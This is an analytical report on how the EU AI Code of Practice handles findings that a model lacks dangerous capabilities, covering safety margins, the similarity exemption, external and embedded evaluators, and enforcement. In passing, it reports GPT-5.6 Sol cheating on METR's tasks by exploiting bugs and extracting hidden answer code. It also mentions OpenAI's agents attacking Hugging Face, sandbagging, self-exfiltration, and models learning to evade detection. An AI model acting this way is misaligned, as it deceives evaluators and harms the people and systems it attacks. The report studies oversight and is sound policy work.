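Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Those grounds can be a change to the model or new evidence about an unchanged model. With only 2 points remaining, a small change or a little new evidence would be enough for the company in the example. The table shows what might happen after release.

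| Situation | Measured score | Possible under-elicitation | Expected later gains | Total | Below 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 41 | 8 | 9 | 58 | Yes |
| Researchers publish a better way to elicit such models | 41 | 12 | 9 | 62 | No |
| A new search tool adds 6 points, and the company expects 9 more | 47 | 8 | 9 | 64 | No |
| The same tool adds 6 points, and the company expects only 3 more | 47 | 8 | 3 | 58 | Yes |

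In the second row, the model is unchanged, but the company has learned that its tests missed more than it thought. Measure 7.6 covers this case by listing improvements in testing methods among the possible grounds for an update. A finding can therefore become outdated when other people develop better tests.

The last two rows differ only in how much further improvement the company expects. The margin has to cover improvements made after the time of assessment, so a new assessment needs a new allowance. The company could argue that its original 9 points included the search tool, which leaves 3 points for future gains. It can defend that smaller number if it has few upgrades left to make. If it plans to continue at the same rate, it should use 9 again, and the finding fails.

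When a company deliberately changes its model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. When the update is needed for another reason, the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete it. Once the update is complete, the company has five business days to give it to the AI Office, or longer if it qualifies for the 15-day delay.

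Serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model from another company, can also be grounds for an update. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that one such incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act. Such incidents are direct evidence about capability, so if agents based on a model break into a real company, a finding that the model falls below a cyber tier needs re-examination, even if its test scores have not changed. Competitors with similar models would have reason to check their own findings.

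Even without such an event, signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model has not changed, if it qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

If a finding failed, the company would have to treat the model as having reached the tier and decide whether the risk was still acceptable, but it would not automatically have to take the model off the market. It might add the safeguards that its Framework lists for that tier and do a new assessment. If the risk remained unacceptable, it would have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

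### Companies choose their own tiers

In the example, the model passed because the company set the tier at 60%. If it had set the tier at 55%, the same model with the same allowances would have failed by 3 points. A company with a promising product has an incentive to set a high tier.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), written by experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, finds that the requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Because companies use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, their results are hard to compare. If one model scores 41% on a test where the risk tier starts at 60%, and another scores 70% on a different test where it starts at 85%, an official cannot tell from these scores which model is more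 dangerous.

The Code requires signatories to justify their choices. The Framework must explain how the tiers ensure that each risk is acceptable, and the Model Report must apply that reasoning to the model. The company therefore has to explain why a model that completed 59% of the tasks would not give dangerous help, and its own data may make this harder. If specialists scored 52% on the same test, the model would have outperformed them and still be below the tier. The company might reply that the test measures knowledge, while making a weapon also takes manual skill and materials. An official can examine that argument and ask for evidence.

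There are also good reasons not to write a score into the Code. No test for the four risks is generally accepted, and a score chosen in July 2025 would probably be out of date by now. Companies would also have an incentive to design their models around a fixed public test. A company usually knows more than a regulator about what its model can do, so it makes sense for the company to propose the tier.

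The duty to justify works best against a careless or inconsistent company. If a company raises its tier from 60% to 70% after a disappointing result, it must record how and why in the Framework's list of changes, and the AI Office will receive the new version. The duty is much weaker against a company that sets its tier too high from the start and defends it well. To detect that, the AI Office needs some independent idea of where the danger begins, and other companies' reports will not provide one if their results are not comparable.

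GovAI recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. The standard format seems more urgent because it would let officials compare companies without forcing them all to use the same tier. Companies could adopt some of the recommendations immediately, but others would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

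GovAI also found that companies have focused on testing their standard public products and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which selected users may get a model with fewer restrictions. A sound finding about the model without safeguards would also apply to those users, but one that relied partly on the model refusing requests would not. The users with the most expertise might therefore get the version that the company had examined least.

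The Code provides a modest internal check on these choices. A signatory can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility by putting risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or product development, with a board committee overseeing the process. Such an executive has less reason to favour a convenient tier, although they still work for the company.

Some companies' Frameworks also include a "marginal-risk" clause, under which a provider may consider advancing its model's capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. How much danger the new model adds then matters more than whether it falls below a tier. Signatories discussed these clauses in July 2026 at a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use them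 only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If companies used them more freely, a firm that wrongly found its model lacked a dangerous capability could give its competitors a reason to take the same risk.

### What the public can read

The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and the safeguards, but signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. If the model counts as similarly safe or safer, they need not publish a summary.

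The company in the example could comply by writing that its model "remains below our higher biological tier after extensive testing". Measure 10.2 does not expressly require it to publish the score, the tier, the allowances or the 2 points that remain. Without them, a biologist would have nothing specific to dispute. Publishing the 200 tasks might help people misuse the model or train another one to pass the test, but that is no reason to withhold the four numbers, which would show outsiders how close the decision was without revealing how to make a weapon.

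No signatory appears to have published a document it identifies as a summary under Measure 10.2. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company's practices align with the Code, including its model reporting and its use of outside experts. Tech Jacks Solutions relays trade-press reports, which it could not verify, that OpenAI has committed in that document to publishing a Model Report every six months for its most capable models. The Code requires only that the AI Office receive such updates, so regular publication would exceed that requirement.

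Large developers already publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests carried out before its release. A system card could serve as the summary, because the Code prescribes no format. Some contain far more detail than Measure 10.2 requires, but the company decides what to include, and readers cannot tell which results it sent to the AI Office but left out of the card.

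## The EU exemption for models similar to one already accepted

A signatory of the Code can avoid the published summary, and some of the testing behind it, by showing that its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model may qualify for the exemption on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

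It is the company that has accepted the earlier model's risk, and the AI Office need not have agreed.

### The conditions for each model

A model can serve as a reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and given the AI Office the Model Report.
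- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a company knows enough about a model to use it as a reference if the model is its own or if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. A small company therefore can't normally use a competitor's closed model as its reference. Even an open model may not qualify if its developer has kept the training details private.

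The new model has to meet three further conditions:

- After going through the model's risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
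- No known difference between the two models could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and the company has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

The benchmarks can be lightweight, but they must be state of the art, and the company must run them under the Code's ordinary evaluation rules, including those on elicitation. It must also keep a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

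Published copies of these conditions differ on benchmarks. The PDF by Samwald and colleagues refers only to "relevant" benchmarks, while the Future of Life Institute's web copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires benchmarks for both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. A company that ran both kinds of benchmark would satisfy either wording.

According to the glossary, each comparison concerns a single version of a model, so the version a company sells to the public might qualify for the exemption while a less restricted version for vetted biologists does not.

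### Which duties fall away

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Access for external evaluators after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Six-monthly update of the Model Report | The model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
| Published summary of the Model Report | The model qualifies; the Code does not specify for how many risks |
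| Published summary of the Framework | All the company's models qualify |

Because of the gap in the fourth row, a company could argue that if its model qualifies for one risk, it need not publish anything about the other three. Requiring the model to qualify for every risk would be more sensible, since the summary covers the whole assessment and the recitals call for interpretation in light of the Code's purpose.

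The company must still write a Model Report. Measure 7.3(1)(h) requires it to justify in the report how both models meet their conditions, and it must also explain why it used no external evaluator. After release, it must monitor the model, report serious incidents and update the report if something materially undermines its reasoning. But without a published summary, the public may never learn that the company relied on a comparison.

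The Code is less clear about how far the company may reduce its own testing. METR's example framework allows lighter evaluations that confirm the model is still within established limits, although METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the Code. Appendix 2 mentions "reduced" parts of the assessment, but no Measure expressly reduces the testing a company must do itself. The best support for METR's approach is a recital under which signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks.

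### Three successors to one model

Suppose a company has fully assessed a model that answers 52% of 2,500 short biology questions correctly. It then trains three new models, which score 52%, 53% and 55%. The Code does not specify how large a rise in score would materially increase the risk, but the company concludes from earlier studies of how much such models help people that a rise of up to 4 points would not.

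The company can apply the safety margin using a method from drug trials that compare a new treatment with an existing one. It can require that the rise in score over the reference model, plus the margin of error, stay below the largest rise it considers harmless. It can't just add a few points to the new score, as it would when comparing a model with a risk tier, because a model that scored the same as the reference would then fail, and the Code expressly allows equal scores.

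By the same formula as in the previous section, the standard error of a single score is about 1 point. For the difference between two scores it is about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. (This treats the scores as independent. Both models answer the same questions, so the real error is probably smaller.)

| Successor | Score | Rise | Rise plus margin of error | Below 4? |
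|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 0 | 2.8 | Yes |
| B | 53 | 1 | 3.8 | Yes |
| C | 55 | 3 | 5.8 | No |

A and B meet the score condition. C does not, because the test is too imprecise to rule out a rise of more than 4 points. If the test had about 20,000 questions, the margin of error would fall to just under 1 point and C would narrowly pass.

If the company could treat any rise within the margin of error as no rise, a less precise test would make it easier to qualify for the exemption. On 400 questions the margin is about 7 points, so even C would count as equal to the reference. The Code allows only a negligible margin of error, and 7 points is hardly negligible.

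An official could still reject B, because its score is higher and the 4-point allowance is the company's own estimate. The European Commission describes the signatories' taskforce as a way to apply the Code coherently, so it is a suitable place to agree on what counts as a minor increase.

Model A might also fail to qualify, despite its identical score. If it can interpret photographs of a failed experiment and the reference model could only read text, it could help a novice in a new way. The company would then have to explain both a different risk scenario and a known difference between the models.

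### Whether small rises can accumulate

If B could become the reference for a model scoring 54%, and that model the reference for one scoring 55%, ten one-point steps would take the company's models from 52% to 62%. Each rise would look minor, and no external evaluator would have tested any of the ten new models.

Appendix 2.1 should prevent this. A reference model released since the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and B skipped part of it. The company therefore has to compare its next model with the original, which scored 52%. A model scoring 54% would be 2 points higher, or 4.8 with the margin of error added, so it would not qualify for the exemption.

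Appendix 2.2 suggests that B did not complete the full assessment. When a reference model loses its status, the company must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which would make little sense if the process were already complete. The company could still argue that B completed the assessment because the exemption is one of its rules. An express bar on using exempted models as references would have settled the point.

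The company can legitimately raise the baseline by assessing B in full. Scores may then keep rising from one reference model to the next, but each reference model must pass a comparison with the risk tier, including a safety margin, and the company must again seek external evaluation.

Small changes to a model already on sale are harder to catch. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by METR, treat everything a provider later develops from one large pre-training run as part of the same model. A company could raise the model's benchmark scores by a point every few months through further training and new tools, without any single change being material enough to require an updated model report. The six-monthly update would normally reveal the total gain for the company's most capable models, but a model that qualifies as similarly safe for every risk is exempt from it. To keep that status honestly,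 the company would have to compare each new version with the reference model rather than with the previous version.

### Older models as references

Models marketed before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment or a Model Report. The drafters' statement, published with the chapter, named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market at the time.

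Claude Opus 4 illustrates the problem. METR notes that Anthropic classified the model at the company's biological threshold as a precaution and added safeguards. Anthropic could therefore use Opus 4 as its reference model for biological risk even though it had not found that the model lacked the capabilities described by that threshold. A successor with similar abilities but weaker filters would not qualify for the exemption, because of the known difference in safeguards. If its filters were equally good, it could skip external evaluation, although the Code had never required a full assessment of Opus 4.

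No model could have completed the Code's assessment on the day the Code appeared, so the clause was probably included to let providers use the exemption from the start. A provider can also point to more than a year of wide use. This is real evidence, but mostly about the version with safeguards, and rare attempts to cause a catastrophe might not have come to light.

The clause matters less as models improve, because a new flagship model will usually outscore anything from mid-2025. It mainly helps smaller models and developers some way behind the frontier. The clause has no end date, but 2 August 2027 would be a sensible one, because older models must comply with the Act by then.

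If an assessment found an older model's risks unacceptable, that model would no longer qualify as a reference. The company would have six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. For example, if the older model lost its reference status on 1 September 2027, the newer one could stay on sale until 1 March 2028 without an external evaluation. The company's other duties would still apply during those six months, so if the same evidence showed that the newer model's risk was unacceptable, the company would have to act on it without waiting for the deadline.

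### What light benchmarks can miss

Equal benchmark scores show that two models are equally good at what the benchmarks measure. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks in the new European rules. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that concern regulators.

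Better benchmark questions would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks written by people can test only for risks that someone has already thought of. A new model might match its predecessor on every biology question but also have learned to plan a month of laboratory work, which no short question would reveal.

The Code provides some protection against this. The company must consider new risk scenarios before it looks at the scores, and the ordinary rules for evaluations include open-ended testing. The condition on differences between the models is weaker because it covers only differences that are known or that the company has reasonable grounds to suspect, and a company that looks less carefully will know of fewer. The exemption also removes the external evaluators, who might have tried something the company's staff had not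 considered.

One remedy is to search for differences directly. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares methods that automatically look for systematic differences in behaviour between models. Some have a language model describe the differences in words, while others examine features inside the models. Appendix 2 does not expressly require such a search, but it suits a rule based on comparison better than a list of scores does, although it too may miss an ability that the model rarely shows.

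### The case for sparing repeated tests

The exemption makes most sense for smaller versions of an assessed model. Suppose the company with the 52% model also trains a smaller one that has the same tools and safeguards and scores 44%. A second round of external testing would probably add little, and qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code has a separate exception for companies that cannot find one. Their time is better spent on a model that might have crossed a threshold. That is a good reason to keep the exemption, at least where the smaller model scores much lower and differs in little but size.

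Even then, the company has to consider price. Suppose the large model succeeds at a cyberattack in 8% of attempts and the small one in 5%, but an attacker can make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so the company should treat the lower price as a difference between the models, even though the small model scores lower on every benchmark.

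The small model has no reference model until the AI Office has received the large model's report. A company that launched both on the same day and used the Code's 15-day delay for the large model's report would have difficulty claiming the exemption for the small one at launch.

### Models weaker than one anyone can download

Commitment 6, which covers protection against theft and unauthorised access, has its own exemption based on comparison with another model. It does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable parameters, because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is free.

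The test in Commitment 6 is stricter than Appendix 2 in one respect, because the company's model must be less capable than the open model, not equally capable. Otherwise it is much looser, because the open model need not be safe, the company needs no inside knowledge of it, and the comparison has no set benchmarks or safety margin. The exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess its own model's risks and report on them.

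"Inferior" is also hard to apply to models with uneven abilities. A science model might be worse than the best open model at law, history and programming but better at virology. If the comparison were based on overall ability, the company could leave this model unprotected, even though a bioterrorist might want to steal it. Given the Code's purpose, the company should have to show that the model is inferior in every capability relevant to a systemic risk. It should also compare the models without their safeguards, since a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop it refusing harmful requests.

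The argument about theft doesn't cover all of the Commitment's measures, which are also meant to stop insiders from sabotaging a model's training and to prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Either can still cause harm even if a better open model exists.

Because the comparison includes models released by anyone, a company may be free of its security duties under Commitment 6 a day after a competitor publishes a stronger model, even though its own model has not changed.

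## Independent evaluators under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, in addition to running their own tests, unless the model qualifies for the similarity exemption. The requirement applies to each systemic risk. A company may therefore need several evaluators for one model, because a specialist in pathogens is unlikely to be qualified to test for cyberattacks.

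Independent evaluators supply evidence, but the company still judges whether its model lacks a dangerous capability. Appendix 3.5 does not let the evaluators veto the release or require them to state whether they agree with the company's finding. The company only has to describe in its Model Report whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed.

### When a company finds no evaluator

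A company may release a model without external evaluation if it tried to appoint qualified evaluators and failed. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then treat the lack of external evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In the earlier example of a Model Report, a company's model scored 41 against a tier of 60, and allowances of 8 points for under-elicitation and 9 for later gains brought the total to 58. If the company found no evaluator and added 2 points for the missing check, the total would reach 60 and the finding would fail. The Code does not specify the size of this addition, but the company could base it on how much outside testers had raised the scores of its earlier models.

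The search also has to fit the release schedule. If the company plans to release its model on 1 March 2027, a 20-business-day call followed by a test of the same length would have to begin by 4 January. That leaves no time for holidays, choosing an evaluator or negotiating a contract.

A company could make its search for an evaluator fail by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, such as letting the company approve the conclusions. The AI Office would have good grounds to object, because an evaluator who accepted those terms would not be independent under the Code. But the AI Office might not learn of the failed search until it received the Model Report, in which Measure 7.4 requires the company to justify why it used no evaluator. The model could already be on sale by then.

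### Who counts as independent

The Code by Samwald and colleagues defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, protected by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

The definition does not forbid payment. An organisation that earns 2% of its income from a developer can afford to lose the contract, while one that earns 60% probably can't. The Code doesn't set the share of income at which an evaluator becomes dependent. It is also unclear whether "dependence" covers an evaluator who could manage without the developer's money but would like to be hired again.

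Besides being independent, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. If they need commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them. The security requirement makes sense because a tester may have access to a version of the model that answers dangerous questions, but it favours established organisations over university groups with little money for security.

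### Access before and after release

External evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers, including the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they also get relevant training data, earlier test results, and the model's written reasoning, activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output).

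The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could train its next model to handle the test questions, which would make the test useless.

Measure 3.5 also requires external access after a model's release. Unless the similarity exemption applies, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, for each systemic risk, to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, including the written reasoning of both where available. It must publish its criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. Evaluators can then test a finding with methods that did not exist when the company made it.

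The company may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing their findings. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent ban on retaliation for tests done before release.

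Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report that a company sends to the AI Office to include any available reports by the external evaluators who took part in the assessment, and to explain the choice of evaluator. Under Measure 7.3, the company must either describe the evaluators' access in the Model Report or have the evaluators describe it to the AI Office directly. The second option is better because evaluators have less reason than the company to describe brief or unreliable access as adequate.

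The duty to include evaluators' reports covers only reports that exist, and applies only as far as confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication allow. A non-disclosure agreement that protects only the company's own secrets should not keep a report from the AI Office, since the company can waive it.

### How much access is enough

The Code requires "adequate" access but leaves much of the detail to what is "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make this more concrete in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it and time for testing, then combine these into three levels. They match each level to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

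| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs, including written reasoning and versions without refusal training or filters | Basic facts about training data, tools and the company's own results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its words | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
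| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal states | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

Limited access makes a test more likely to miss a dangerous capability (a false negative). Evaluators who can only send prompts see a tiny sample of what the model can produce, and their result depends heavily on which prompts they try. If a model completes a dangerous task once in every 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no success, but a million attempts by users would produce about 100 successes. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if it never appears in testing.

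Further training can bring out abilities that prompting does not, and access to the model's activations may help reveal sandbagging. Evaluators who know the company's standing instructions to the model can also check whether the model failed a task because of those instructions or because it lacks the ability.

Evaluators also need time to build new tests, fix bugs and repeat failed runs. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a full week would be less time than the lowest level in the table.

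The match between levels and standards is the paper's interpretation of the Code, based on public information about what companies provide. The paper sensibly suggests that AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. For a finding close to a tier, AL2 is the better reading of the Code, because external evaluators have to meet its requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. That requirement lists further training among its methods, and evaluators can't train a model if they may only send it prompts.

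Companies have reason to hesitate to give evaluators this access, since the probabilities behind a model's words can reveal details of its design, and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. According to the paper, evaluators can work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, so the model never leaves the company's servers. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for leading developers.

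### METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an external evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the main test produced no usable result. METR did not present it as an evaluation under the Code, but the same problem could arise in one. OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. The access to the model corresponds roughly to AL1.

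METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model can run. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, even if it finishes each one in ten minutes.

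GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
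|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. That is the dangerous error when the finding is that a model lacks a capability. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it did not show. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

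METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

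The judgment is plausible because even one of the world's best models could fall well short of fully automating AI research. However, the evidence would not support a finding about a nearer threshold. A trend drawn from earlier models can't rule out that a new model has departed from it, and the scores that might have revealed this came from the developer. METR's own test didn't establish a safety margin either, because its estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

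The terms of the evaluation also limited METR's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant to check for confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

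### Evaluators inside the companies

METR also wrote that if later models misbehaved less visibly, they might have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional test before release could not settle whether they had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. The Code's external tests are part of the full assessment that a company must complete before release, but a model can do harm inside the company months earlier.

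On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun work there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a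 redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Of the embedded projects, this one comes closest to checking a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but unfortunately it has some of the weakest publication rights.

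OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can use some of the internal resources available to OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This work mostly examines what a model tends to do. It matters for the risk of losing control of a model, but it would not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

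Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo's terms support his argument, because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

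Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Although the lack of standards explains why a first attempt might be imperfect, it doesn't explain why evaluators with "employee-like access" can't read internal messages.

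Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information, and that two of them blamed their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Measure 3.5 of the Code bans retaliation against evaluators but not against the employees who speak to them.

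### Can a company choose its own examiner?

A common objection to all these arrangements is that an evaluator chosen by the developer cannot be independent. The developer decides which evaluators to admit, what they may examine and whether to invite them back. Accenture, another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, is clearly open to this objection. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

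The Code partly addresses the objection. Its definition excludes evaluators who depend on the developer or whose conclusions the developer controls, and evaluators can tell the AI Office directly if their access was poor. A company that chooses its evaluator also does not necessarily determine the evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR still reported the cheating, rejected its own headline figures and described OpenAI's power to block publication.

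Accenture would be a hard case under the definition. It is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a strong commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. The AI Office could treat the joint business as a conflict of interest that the firm's policies must address, but the open letter's rule would be clearer and easier to enforce.

The Code does much less about how companies select evaluators. Suppose the developer scored the model at 41, and five qualified and honest evaluators, using different methods, would score it at 42, 44, 46, 49 and 53. With the same 9 points added for later gains, only the score of 53 would put the model above the tier of 60. A company familiar with the evaluators' earlier work could avoid the fifth one without pressuring anyone. Measure 7.4 requires the company to explain its choice using the qualification criteria, which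 all five meet, so it would not have to mention the evaluator it passed over.

The AI Office could remove this advantage by assigning evaluators itself or picking them at random from a list of qualified ones, but the Code provides for neither. The Code's rules on access after release help somewhat. They call for an adequate number of evaluators and published selection criteria, which make it harder to keep the fifth evaluator out, but customers would already be using the model by then.

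## How the European Commission can contest a finding

The European Commission does not approve models before release, so it will usually contest a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability after the model is already on the market. *Article 88* of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act, but they cannot enforce these duties themselves.

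By December 2026, four months after its powers took effect, the only one the Commission was publicly known to have used was the request for information, which is the mildest.

### Who can raise a doubt

The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. That is a low standard, and the alert only has to name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Future of Life Institute notes that an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members (31 if all 60 seats are filled), and that the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

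The panel may have little information about a model, but under Article 91 it can ask the Commission to request more from the provider. The panel must substantiate its request, and the information must be necessary for its work.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the European Commission. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about the systemic-risk duties as well as the general ones. These companies use the model every day and may notice abilities that its developer missed. The Commission has also opened a confidential whistleblower tool, which may be more useful for contesting a finding because an employee would know if the testers had run out of time.

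The Future of Life Institute suggests that members of the public could complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this reading of the Act.

### From documents to recall

| Step | Trigger | Standard | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects a risk | Reason to suspect | Nothing yet |
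| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants to check compliance | The information is necessary for that check | Supply its documentation and any further information requested |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | A stated purpose and reasons, after consulting the member states' AI Board | Give access to the model |
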